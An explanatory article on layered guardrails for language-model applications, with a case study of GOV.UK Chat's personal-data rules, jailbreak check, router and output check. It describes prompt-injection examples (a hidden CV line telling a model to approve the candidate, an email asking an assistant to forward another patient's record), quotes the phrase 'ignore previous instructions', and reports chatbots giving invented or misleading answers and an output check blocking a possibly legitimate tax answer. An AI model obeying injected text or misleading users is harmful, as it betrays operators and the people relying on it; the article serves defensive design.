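# Layered defences for language-model applications: rules, hallucination monitoring, data-loss prevention and content moderation

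## Why rules and access controls built for ordinary software fall short in front of a language model

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a likely next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Companies and public bodies use these models to build applications, such as assistants that answer customers' questions, search an organisation's documents, draft emails or sort job applications. For each reply, the application assembles all the text the model will receive, called the prompt, from the developer's instructions, the user's message and any relevant documents. The model returns free text, which the application either shows to somebody or acts on.

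Two long-established tools for protecting software are still used around language-model applications. Rule-based detection compares text with fixed patterns, such as a list of banned phrases or the format of a card number. Access control sets out which people or programs may read or change which data. Neither tool does much about a fluent but false reply. Both can miss confidential information disclosed in a summary, or a request for dangerous instructions phrased in words that aren't on any list. Some of these failures are caused by attackers, but many involve no attacker. Operators, the organisations that run the applications, therefore add guardrails, which are checks outside the model that can block, change or flag an input or an output.

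### How a model chooses its words

Suppose a clinic's assistant has so far produced the words "The clinic opens at". The model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Say "eight" has a probability of 0.70, "nine" 0.25 and "ten" 0.05, and no other token has any real chance. The software picks one token at random in those proportions, a step called sampling, then adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next token. If 1,000 patients ask, about 700 will read that the clinic opens at eight, 250 at nine and 50 at ten.

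A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most probable token. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, and after rescaling "eight" has about 88%, "nine" about 11% and "ten" less than 1%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of the most probable token approaches 100%, and at temperature 0 the software always picks that token.

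These numbers reflect how likely each continuation is given the model's training and the prompt, not whether it is true. If the clinic moved its opening time from eight to nine last month and nobody updated the document in the prompt, the model at temperature 0 tells every patient eight, while sampling would have given a quarter of them the right time.

### Why replies vary even at temperature zero

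In practice, a language model is usually not deterministic even at temperature 0, where the same prompt should always yield the same reply. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), explains why. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, for instance, 1,230 plus 23.4 comes out as 1,250, and the remaining 3.4 is lost before the next addition.

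Thinking Machines Lab found that batching is the main reason a model can give different replies to the same prompt. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the group varies with traffic. When the size changes, the software divides its long sums differently, which changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one ranks first, and the replies then diverge because each continues from different text. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips (GPUs) that run the models, because a chip's many cores work in parallel and may finish in an unpredictable order. But the same matrix multiplication, run 1,000 times on the same chip, gives the same result to the last bit.

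The lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a large open model of the Qwen3 family at temperature 0. It got 80 different replies, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, so this difference shows variation rather than error, but nothing in the mechanism limits the variation to harmless synonyms. When the lab rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch, all 1,000 replies were identical. But a batch of 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions, compared with 26 seconds with the standard software.

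Others have since adopted the fix. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program for running models on a server. But an operator who rents a model over the internet gets such a mode only if the provider runs it. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the GPUs can also alter replies significantly. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and change how often the answers are right.

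Perfect repeatability would leave most of the difficulty in place, because it guarantees the same reply only to the same prompt, and users word their prompts differently. One patient writes "When do you open?" and another writes "what time are u open tmrw". A tester who finds that a tax calculator is right at £30,000 and at £30,002 has good reason to trust it at £30,001, because a programmer wrote one rule that covers all three. Nobody wrote a rule that covers both patients' questions, so a correct reply to one gives less assurance about the other. If a discrepancy in a distant decimal place can swap one phrase in the reply for another, so can a different word in the question, which changes the model's calculations far more.

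### What this does to testing

If a fault appears in 1% of replies, there is a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance that 100 independent trials will all miss it. A tester needs 299 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 100 trials show no fault, that rules out, with 95% confidence, only fault rates above roughly 3%. An assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day would produce the 1% fault about 100 times daily.

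This arithmetic is optimistic because it relies on the trials resembling the questions real users will ask. It also favours attackers, who need only one success. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries.

Language models are also hard to test because their answers can change over time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and reported the first results in October 2026. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, its staff marked by hand the repeated answers to 22 questions, ranging from simple facts to contested civic matters such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, defined as giving materially the same answer over time and across different phrasings. Many answers were accurate,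 and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic questions. However, some replies presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several models gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in "a handful of cases", including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

A model's answers to the same question can change over time, sometimes introducing new errors. From February 2026, reporters at the charity Full Fact asked several models about dubious claims shortly before publishing fact checks on them, then asked again afterwards (Full Fact, 2026). They counted 39 major errors in the first five months. Some answers improved once the fact check was online, but others contained new errors. Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, at first attributed an invented remark to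 New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, and later dropped the remark but denied that Mamdani was the mayor. OpenAI and Google both objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel rather than their consumer products, and Google added that the Gemini models tested were out of date. These objections bear on how often the public sees such errors, but they matter less for an operator, who typically builds on that same developer channel.

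An answer can change because of sampling, a model update or new web pages, and asking the same question every day does not by itself show which of these caused the change. In each case, a test passed one day gives limited assurance about the next, so checks have to run while the service is live.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Engineers who built the older controls assumed that a program would keep behaving as it did in testing, that bad input has a recognisable form, that a program keeps its instructions separate from the data it handles, and that protecting a file protects its contents.

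In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cybersecurity agency, discussed the separation of instructions from data in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to a database. In SQL injection, a website pastes what a visitor has typed straight into such a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a surname field can get the database to execute it. Prompt injection is a newer attack in which text from an untrusted source makes a model act against its developer's intention.

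Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The programmer sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately to fill it. The database engine treats that text as a value, never as a command, whatever it says. Because this method doesn't depend on recognising an attack, it also works against attacks nobody has thought of yet. David C notes that comparable fixes exist for other old weaknesses. For example, some ARM processors tag regions of memory by purpose and enforce the distinction.

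A prompt has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. The NCSC's example is a recruiter's system that instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, then appends each candidate's CV. A candidate hides a line in the document telling the model to approve it for interview. The model receives the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's line as one sequence of tokens and predicts what comes next. Developers can put labels around the CV to mark it as data, but the labels are more tokens in the same sequence. They can also train the model to prioritise the developer's instructions, or add a detector for suspicious text. David C regards all of these measures as attempts to impose a distinction on a technology that lacks it. They make a successful attack less likely but still possible, and he warns against any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

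David C instead compares the problem to what security engineers call a confused deputy: a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Suppose the clinic's assistant can look up appointments and send email, and an incoming message asks it to forward another patient's details. The sender isn't allowed to see those details, but the assistant is, so the access-control system accepts its credentials and releases the record. In a conventional program, engineers can fix this by making the deputy check on whose authority each request is made. A model can't reliably tell whose words it is acting on, so David C calls it "inherently confusable". The risk therefore remains, and engineers have to limit how likely an attack is to succeed and how much harm it can do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for an organisation that can't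 tolerate the remaining risk.

For the same reason, bad input to a language model need not have a recognisable form. The NCSC advises wariness of lists of known bad phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways. Such a list would also block a security trainer who asks what the phrase means. Rules remain useful for finding things with a fixed form, such as card numbers, but a wrong opening time has no such form because "eight" and "nine" are both ordinary words.

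The argument is based on how current models work rather than on experiments, and its author claims only "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection in the way that parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. The argument would not apply to a model that handled instructions and data by separate routes. It also does not establish how often a given detector fails, which has to be measured.

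David C wants designers to rely more on fixed rules, in the form of deterministic safeguards that contain no language model and limit what the system can do after the model has been fooled. One simple rule is that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has, an idea he takes from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant that processes email from strangers has no access to privileged tools, so a hidden instruction in an email can do little. CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, develops fixed rules of this kind much further. David C also recommends logging inputs, outputs and tool use, since attackers tend to need several attempts and the failed ones leave traces.

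Rules on actions also fall short because they govern only what an assistant does, while much of the harm at issue comes from what it writes. For example, an assistant with no tools can still tell patients the wrong time.

### When the content leaves the file behind

Access control determines whether a person or program may open a file. This protects ordinary documents fairly well, because the sensitive content stays in the file until somebody copies it. A language model routinely turns content into new text. It can summarise a confidential report, translate it or answer a question from it, and its reply does not automatically carry the file's permissions. Users can also leak data through what they enter into a model. An employee who is allowed to read the salary list might paste it into an outside chatbot to tidy it up. The data then leaves the organisation even though every permission has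 worked as intended. A pattern rule might catch a column of figures, but it would be unlikely to catch the sentence "the finance director earns about twice what the head of sales does".

Passwords are not safe in the prompt either, because a user may one day read them. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes ranked lists of security risks, includes "hidden context exposure" in its 2026 list for language-model applications. The term covers the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the tools available to the model, and any documents that the application adds out of the user's sight. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account of the list by the security company Invicti, quotes the list's advice to assume that users can discover all of this context and to treat none of it as secret.

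### What practitioners fear and what the records show

That list also offers a rough measure of which failures occur in practice. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. For the *OWASP GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), published in early August, the OWASP GenAI Security Project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one-quarter. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP chose this weighting so that a wide gap between practitioners' views and the incident data could move an entry by a tier, without imperfect data determining the whole list.

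The practitioner vote and the incident data agreed on the leaking of confidential information, which kept second place, but they disagreed on prompt injection. Practitioners voted it the leading risk, as they had in both earlier editions, yet it would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP attributes the difference to a "defence effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this reading, the low count reflects effective defences and understates the danger.

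The explanation is plausible, but the incident counts can't confirm it. Counts would also be low if successful injections were rare for some other reason, if victims kept them quiet, or if reports recorded the result (such as a data leak) and not the cause. Invicti's claim that low incident counts mean the defences are working goes further than OWASP's reasoning allows. Prompt injection remains in first place because of the weight OWASP gave to expert opinion. That may well be the right choice for a threat from intelligent adversaries, since past incidents are a poor predictor of future attacks.

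Misinformation showed the opposite pattern. OWASP defines misinformation as output that is incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading but credible enough to influence a decision or an automated action. This includes hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact, as well as errors from ambiguous prompts and biased data. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom in their vote, but it ranked near the top in the incident record, the widest gap on the list. It rose from ninth to seventh, and could hardly have risen much further because the vote carried three-quarters of the weight. OWASP attributes the gap to model output now feeding directly into decisions and tools, so that a wrong answer leads to a wrong action. Invicti gives an invented example in which a coding assistant reports a critical flaw that does not exist and an engineer spends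 three hours looking for it.

Most false answers are never reported, so public vulnerability databases are a poor guide to their true number. If anything, this strengthens the finding, because an error with no attacker behind it came near the top even in a collection built for security flaws. In a statement from the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the list, reaches a conclusion close to the NCSC's. He advises assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and putting enforceable controls around what the system can access, decide and do.

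### Four kinds of check

Operators answer these failures with four kinds of check, which differ in what they compare the text with.

| Kind of check | Failure it addresses | What it compares | What tends to escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Known bad patterns and forbidden actions | Text with a pattern, or a request with a list of permissions | Anything reworded or without a fixed form |
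| Hallucination monitoring | False or unsupported statements | A reply with a source text | Errors in the source itself |
| Data-loss prevention (DLP) | Sensitive data going where it should not | Text and its destination with a description of protected data | Paraphrase and inference |
| Content moderation | Text of prohibited kinds, such as instructions for violence | Text with examples or a written policy | Disguised requests and borderline cases |

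Fixed rules on text usually rely on regular expressions, which are formal descriptions of patterns that a computer can match exactly. Hallucination monitoring is most often a grounding check, which tests whether a given source supports each statement in a reply. This check fits well with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application fetches relevant documents and has the model answer from them, because the application already has the source text. Data-loss prevention (DLP) combines patterns for items with a regular format, such as card numbers, with other methods for less regular items. Content moderation covers ordinary misuse and jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get a model to produce what it is meant to refuse.

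The checks cannot replace one another. If a model wrongly says "The clinic opens at eight", the sentence contains no banned phrase, personal data or violent content, and only a comparison with the current timetable reveals the error. A faithful summary of another patient's record would pass a grounding check because every statement in it has a source, even though it discloses private information. Instructions for making a poison can be accurate, well sourced and free of confidential data. This is the argument for layered defences, in which a message or reply must pass several safeguards one after another.

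Guardrails that don't use fixed rules are often models themselves. A classifier is a trained model that assigns text to a category, usually with a score, and the operator decides how high the score must be before the guardrail acts. An LLM judge is a language model that assesses another model's input or output. Both can handle wordings that no list contains. However, a judge has the same problems it is meant to contain, since its verdict on the same text may vary and the text may include instructions aimed at the judge.

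Because such checks make mistakes, an operator needs to know how many and what kind. The detection rate is the share of bad items that a check flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable items that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually bad. The detection and false-alarm rates describe the check at a given setting, and lowering the score threshold for flagging generally raises both. Precision also depends on how common bad items are, an effect that people tend to misjudge.

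Suppose the clinic's assistant sends 10,000 replies, of which 100 contain a false statement, and a monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. It flags 90 of the 100 bad replies and 198 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 90 of the 288 flagged replies are bad, a precision of 31%. If the assistant improves until only 10 replies in 10,000 are false, the same monitor flags 9 of them along with about 200 good ones. Precision falls to about 4%, and about 24 of every 25 alerts that staff review are false alarms.

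How the operator handles flagged replies therefore matters as much as the rates. Sending 200 good replies to a human reviewer takes some hours of work, while blocking them leaves 200 patients without an answer. A second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses, and it adds false alarms of its own.

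## GOV.UK Chat: pattern rules, question routing and answer checks in one public service

GOV.UK Chat is a chatbot that answers questions about British government services, such as tax, benefits, childcare and driving, using guidance on the government's website, GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service, which runs the site, built the first prototype in July 2023. Its developers have described the chatbot's checks, explained why they chose some of them and published the results of two public pilots, so outsiders can follow a question through the whole system.

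GOV.UK Chat became available in the GOV.UK phone app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and launched officially on 14 May, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). Between those dates, more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions. A website version was still only planned in May. In August, the Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described the tool as experimental.

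The most complete account of the design is *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record dated 7 October 2025 from the parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). To see what each part does, suppose a user asks, "I earn £99,000. If I get a £1,000 pay rise, will I lose tax-free childcare?" Tax-free childcare is a scheme in which the government adds to what working parents pay for childcare.

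### Rejecting personal data by its shape

The first check uses regular expressions, not a language model, to search the message for common kinds of personal data, including email addresses, phone numbers and payment card numbers. If any expression matches, the service rejects the whole message and tells the user, without saving the message to the database or passing it to a model.

DSIT gives two examples of the patterns. The software treats text as an email address if it has an @ sign in the middle, a full stop later on and no spaces. It treats 16 digits with no letters between them as a card number, which DSIT believes it can "safely" conclude.

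The parent's question contains nothing of this kind, so it goes through. The consumer organisation Which? notes in its review of the service that users may state their salary. Four invented messages show where such rules do and don't work.

| Message | What the rules do | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "Please write to joan.shah@example.com about my passport" | Reject it as containing an email address | Yes |
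| "I'm Joan Shah of 14 Mill Lane, Hexham. Can I claim for looking after my mother, who has dementia?" | Accept it | No, it contains a name, an address and a relative's diagnosis |
| "My appeal reference is 4821093755661208. How long will it take?" | Reject it as containing a card number | No, the number is a case reference |
| "My card number starts four eight two one" | Accept it | No, though only part of the number is there |

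The second message is the most sensitive of the four, and the rules miss it because names and addresses have no fixed form. Listing them doesn't help much, since many are also ordinary words. A rule that rejected every message containing the surname Grant would turn away people asking whether they can get a grant. The rule gets the third message wrong because it tests only whether a number looks like a card number, and some reference numbers do. Developers can reduce such errors with a checksum, an arithmetic test that genuine card numbers pass.

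Even data with a regular format gets through if nobody has written a rule for it. National Insurance numbers, for example, consist of two letters, six digits and a final letter. The Government Digital Service's *Stripping Personally Identifiable Information (PII)*, which documents a separate filter for other GOV.UK software, mentions them. DSIT does not name them among the items Chat rejects, but its list isn't exhaustive.

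The two kinds of mistake have very different consequences. A user whose reference number triggers the rule can delete it and ask again, but Joan Shah, whose message went through, may never learn that the service has stored her address. DSIT accepts that the patterns will miss some personal data, and expects the later check on answers to "very likely" catch any that appears in a reply. But hiding Joan's address from her would not protect her, because the risk lies in the stored question, which the service keeps for 12 months.

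Access controls limit that risk. The model runs in cloud accounts that the government controls, so Anthropic, the American company that developed it, cannot see the questions. Team members need permission to read the stored conversations. *GOV.UK Chat*, the Government Digital Service's privacy notice for the app pilot, warns users that the system will process any personal data its filters miss.

### Sorting questions before answering them

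Next, a model checks whether the message is an attempted jailbreak. This call returns only a pass or a fail, according to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (technical documentation, last updated in April 2026). The parent's question should pass easily.

A router then determines what kind of reply the message needs. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) explains that the router uses tool calling, in which a model picks the option that best fits the user's intention from a fixed list. One option covers greetings such as "Hi, how are you?" Others cover requests for advice, which the service declines, and questions that GOV.UK guidance can answer.

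The router matches each message to one of a short list of possible responses. Its output is easier to test than free text because each test question has a correct label. The developers keep a set of these labelled questions and use it to measure the router's precision and its recall, also called the detection rate.

The service can also ask the user to clarify an ambiguous question. The developers added this after noticing in the first pilot that some people phrased questions in ways the system couldn't answer with confidence (Government Digital Service, *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat*, 2026). By March 2026 the service answered 88% of the questions within its scope.

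Depending on the route, the service could treat the parent's message as a factual question and answer it, or treat it as a request for personal advice and decline. It could also ask whether the £99,000 is the parent's whole income, since the right answer depends on that.

Ruby Flanagan, a writer for Which?, was sent down the advice route when she asked how to reduce inheritance tax on her estate. The chatbot told her "I cannot give advice" or that it couldn't answer. A government service has good reason to avoid tax planning. But the router has to separate requests for information from requests for advice, a distinction people rarely make so neatly, and "How do I reduce my tax?" can be either.

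### Finding passages and writing the answer

If the router sends the parent's question on for an answer, the service searches for relevant guidance. GOV.UK has more than 700,000 pages, and some contain personal data that departments publish for legal reasons. Before any question arrives, the service uses labels such as document type to exclude whole documents likely to contain such data. About 100,000 pages remained in October 2025, though official descriptions of the launched service give a figure of 80,000.

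Filtering by document type avoids the weakness of the regular expressions, because the software doesn't need to recognise names. It makes other mistakes, excluding harmless pages of a filtered type and keeping personal data on pages where nobody expected any. But the chatbot can't retrieve a page that isn't in the store, however a user words the question. A rule telling the model not to reveal the page's contents would be much weaker, since a user might get the model to break it.

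The service divides the remaining pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. A second type of model, an embedding model, converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same to the parent's question, and the service fetches the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. This can match "pay rise" with a page that uses only the word "income". The software then reorders the results using weights the developers chose for each type of document, so that current guidance can rank above an old announcement, for example.

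A language model (Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in October 2025) receives the question with these passages and writes the answer. It is instructed to use only GOV.UK guidance and to ignore what it learned in training. It also has to cite the passages it used, so that the service can link to the original pages and avoid made-up web addresses. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the chatbot can give a partial answer.

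Like any prompt instructions, these make a faithful answer more likely but can't guarantee one. They also can't make up for a failed search. If the search doesn't retrieve the passage on income limits, even a model that follows its instructions perfectly will leave the limit out.

### Testing all the output rules in one call

Once the answer is complete, another model call checks it before the user sees anything. The developers added this step after red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The testing had exposed problems that the developers didn't think better instructions could solve. They recorded their design choice on 9 July 2024 in the Government Digital Service's *Output guardrails* (2024).

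They considered making a separate model call for each rule, which would show clearly which rule an answer had broken and let each rule use the model that suited it best. But every call adds cost, can add delay, and counts towards the provider's request limit. Their second option was to put all the rules into one prompt and check them in a single call. This is cheaper and faster, but it is harder to see how the model reached its verdict, and a long, complicated prompt may cause the model to fail. They also considered training a model for the task, which promised accuracy but needed a large set of examples and later retraining.

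Suppose there are ten rules of 200 tokens each and the answer is 300 tokens long. Ten separate calls process 10 × (200 + 300) = 5,000 tokens, because each must include the answer. A single call processes 10 × 200 + 300 = 2,300 tokens.

The developers chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time. In their tests it was accurate enough and used fewer resources than separate calls, and they had a deadline for the first pilot. They accepted that they hadn't yet studied how the order and relative importance of the rules affected the results. They were most concerned about false alarms, which would deprive users of good answers. Missed violations would also harm the service, but the developers judged these "acceptable in a closed pilot".

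Adding rules tends to increase false alarms. If ten rules each have a 1% false-alarm rate, independently of the others, together they block 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%, of good answers. Splitting the rules into separate calls would not change this.

The April 2026 documentation still describes one call that checks all the rules. The call returns `False | None` if the answer is acceptable and `True | "3, 4"` if it breaks rules 3 and 4. The developers can therefore see which rules an answer broke, which restores some of the transparency they gave up in 2024. They still can't be sure that the model checked every rule properly.

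The documentation gives personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric as examples of what the rules exclude. The full wording is private, so outsiders can judge the rules only by their effects. The Government Digital Service's *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025) explains that the developers published most of the code but withheld the prompts because their tests had shown that the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. Keeping the prompts private is sensible, but OWASP's advice to assume that users can discover hidden instructions still applies.

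On her third attempt at the inheritance tax question, Flanagan received a new message saying that the response didn't meet the service's content guidelines because it might be unclear, misleading or amount to professional advice. The router had apparently let the question through and the output check had stopped the answer. The check worked as intended if the answer strayed into advice, but it raised a false alarm if the answer was a fair summary of published rules. A user who never sees the answer can't tell which happened.

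The 2024 reason for tolerating misses no longer holds, because the pilot is over and the service is public. The pilot report does not include a detection rate or a false-alarm rate for the output check, but the answer rate gives a rough ceiling on false alarms. If blocked answers count as unanswered, the check wrongly blocks answers to at most 12% of in-scope questions. The true figure is probably far lower, since unclear questions and failed searches account for some of the 12%.

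The same language model may also be writing and checking the answers, since DSIT names only Claude Sonnet 4 for both tasks. A second call with different instructions can catch things the first one missed, but if the model tends to get a fact wrong when writing, it may also get it wrong when checking.

### Why the answer doesn't appear as it is written

Users waited 10.7 seconds on average for a reply. Consumer chatbots usually hide much of a wait like this by streaming, which means showing each word as soon as the model produces it. The Government Digital Service tried different speeds and ways of displaying answers with 144 people. They were more satisfied with faster answers, and streaming tested well. In March 2026 the developers were considering streaming but expected it to take substantial work, because they would have to redesign some of the safety checks.

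The output check needs the whole answer, so it cannot start until the model has finished writing. If the service streams the text, the user reads it before the check begins. The software could delete a bad answer afterwards, but by then the user may have acted on it or taken a screenshot.

Checking each sentence before releasing it would shorten the wait, but the meaning of a sentence can depend on the next one. The answer to the parent might begin "Yes, you can still get tax-free childcare" and continue "as long as your adjusted net income is not over £100,000". The full answer is correct, but the first part is misleading on its own, and a check run at that point can't establish whether the condition will follow.

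The service could instead recheck everything written so far each time the model finishes a sentence. A ten-sentence answer would then need ten calls, which together process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 sentences instead of ten. This would undo the savings that led the developers to use a single call. A mixed design could quickly screen each sentence for obviously prohibited content and run a slower check on the complete answer, but users would still see some text before the slower check finished.

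### Logs and later changes

The service records questions, answers and the individual model responses. Automated monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for a person to review, and the team uses an administration tool to examine answers and look for malicious use. These checks come too late to help a user who received a bad answer, but they can uncover faults that testers didn't think to look for.

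The audience has changed most since the October 2025 record, which describes a four-week trial for at most 2,000 people. The technical accounts of April and May 2026 show the same sequence of checks. The developers designed the system so that they can replace the language model, and they have done so before. The Government Digital Service's *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) shows that Claude was composing the answers by July 2025. Replacing the model can change how the checks behave as well as the answers, so earlier test results may not still apply.

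The Government Digital Service is exploring simple transactions through the chatbot, inspired by the Ukrainian government service Diia.AI, according to its paper *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025). At present, Chat can mislead users but can't submit a form for them. If it gains that ability, checking the text of its answers won't be enough.

### What the pilots measured

The first pilot began in November 2024. Business users reached a web version through links on 30 GOV.UK pages, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, according to ITPro's *UK government trials chatbots in bid to bolster small business support*. In total, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions. Researchers scored 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand, and watched 99 people each attempt five timed tasks. They also collected 576 survey responses and asked 15 people to keep diaries for a week.

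The second pilot, in October 2025, gave 641 iPhone users a test version of the app. They asked 2,670 questions in four weeks, and researchers reviewed the answers to 1,338 that were within the service's scope. Neither pilot compared the system with and without its checks, so the results can't show how much any one layer contributed.

GOV.UK Chat's accuracy rose from 76% at the earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics in the latest one. Subject experts and automated tools assessed the answers, and the Government Digital Service counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards for published content. The answers that failed were not all false, as many addressed only part of the question.

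The increase is also hard to attribute to any one change. Between the two measurements, the developers changed the language model and improved the search, the instructions and the handling of questions. The range of topics grew too. The team credits both its own work and better models.

The accuracy figure and the answer rate together give a better idea of what users experience. The service answers 88 of every 100 questions within its scope. If 90% of those answers are accurate, about 79 questions get an accurate answer, nine get one with an error or omission, and 12 get no answer. The developers could reduce the number of flawed answers by making the service refuse more often, but it would then also refuse some questions it now answers accurately.

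In a follow-up survey of app users, 73% found the tool useful and 64% were satisfied. The report lists only 45 responses for this pilot, so the true share who found it useful could plausibly be from about 59% to 84%, even if those who replied were typical.

The developers report that the guardrails stopped all 508 jailbreak attempts recorded across both pilots. Lloyd of Effra, a government minister, told Parliament the same about the October 2025 pilot (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). This is encouraging, particularly since the team had seen jailbreaks succeed in internal testing (Government Digital Service, *GOV.UK Chat*, 2024). However, the true success rate could still be above zero, even though none of these attempts succeeded.

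If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 508 fail is (1 − p)^508, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.59%. The result is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate of up to about 0.6%, or one in 170. At that rate, someone who made 100 similar attempts would have a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

The limit applies only to attempts like those in the pilots, where people were mostly looking for information. A skilled attacker who spends days on the task may do much better. The calculation also treats the attempts as independent, although one person may have tried the same thing many times.

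The two pilots also used different models. If jailbreak attempts were spread in proportion to the questions, only about 51 of the 508 targeted the newer version. Zero successes in 51 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 5.7%, so the pooled figure may make the current system look better tested than it is.

The count of 508 attempts can also include only those that somebody or something noticed. The developers don't explain how they identified them. If they relied mainly on the jailbreak check, any attempt that got past it would be missing from both the successes and the total. Somebody would have to search a random sample of the other 26,000 questions to estimate how many attempts went unnoticed.

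The developers do not claim that the service is immune. DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and separate security assessors both found it resilient overall, but warned that nobody could guarantee every attempt would fail.

### Correct statements that leave out the deciding fact

The question about a rise from £99,000 comes from a report in *The Times* around the official launch. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service* recounts that someone asked how a £1,000 increase would affect their eligibility for tax-free childcare. The chatbot reportedly replied that they would remain eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit that affected them at that level.

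Each parent can have an adjusted net income of up to £100,000 and remain eligible for the scheme, according to *Childcare*, James Murray's (2025) written answer to Parliament from the Treasury. Adjusted net income includes other taxable income, such as interest on savings, and deducts certain items, such as some pension contributions.

A parent with a salary of exactly £100,000 and no other income therefore remains eligible, as the chatbot said. Taxable interest of £50 would raise the total to £100,050 and make the parent ineligible, while a £2,000 pension contribution could bring it back below the limit. The reported conclusion may have been right for the person who asked, but they couldn't check it without knowing that other income and pension contributions affect eligibility, which the answer left out.

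Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former tax lawyer, told *The Times* that the chatbot gave misleading answers to tax questions. *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) reports that the examples also included capital gains tax. The department disputes his criticism and told National Technology News that the chatbot had responded appropriately to his questions (*UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). That defence is hard to accept for the childcare answer as reported, because a parent so close to the limit obviously needs to know about it.

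Grounding checks are poorly suited to this kind of error because an omitted sentence leaves nothing to compare with the source. The developers do measure completeness in tests that compare replies with an ideal answer. Factual precision is the share of facts in the reply that are correct, and factual recall is the share of facts in the ideal answer that the reply includes.

Suppose the ideal answer to the parent contains four facts: the scheme is open to working parents, the limit is £100,000, other income counts towards it, and parents must confirm their details regularly. A reply with all of these except the limit has a precision of 100% and a recall of 75%. A reply that omits only the need to confirm details would do this parent much less harm, but it gets the same scores because simple averages give every fact equal weight.

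A live check also has no ideal answer to compare the reply with, because the question has only just arrived. A checker could look through the retrieved passages for conditions that the reply omits, but the published documentation doesn't describe such a step. That step would also miss any condition in a passage that the search failed to retrieve.

Independent testers found similar problems in other areas. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group asked the chatbot common tax questions and published the results in *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026). The chatbot answered well when asked whether somebody with £5,000 of bank interest needs to file a tax return, but it wrongly said that no capital gains tax would arise on giving a house to a sister. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a disposal at market value, so tax may be due.

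LITRG also told GOV.UK Chat that it had a pension of £33,000 and asked whether it needed to repay a winter heating payment. The reply began with a confident no. The charge applies when total taxable income is above £35,000, so that answer could be wrong for someone with other income. The reply then suggested checking the threshold, but LITRG worries that many people will stop reading after the first line. If the reply were streamed, that line would appear on the screen before the caveat had been generated.

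Which? found a milder case, in which an answer for landlords correctly explained the £1,000 tax-free allowance but not that they must choose between it and deducting their actual expenses. The answer also omitted new digital reporting rules. A missing page can't explain that omission, because the chatbot explained the rules well when asked about them directly.

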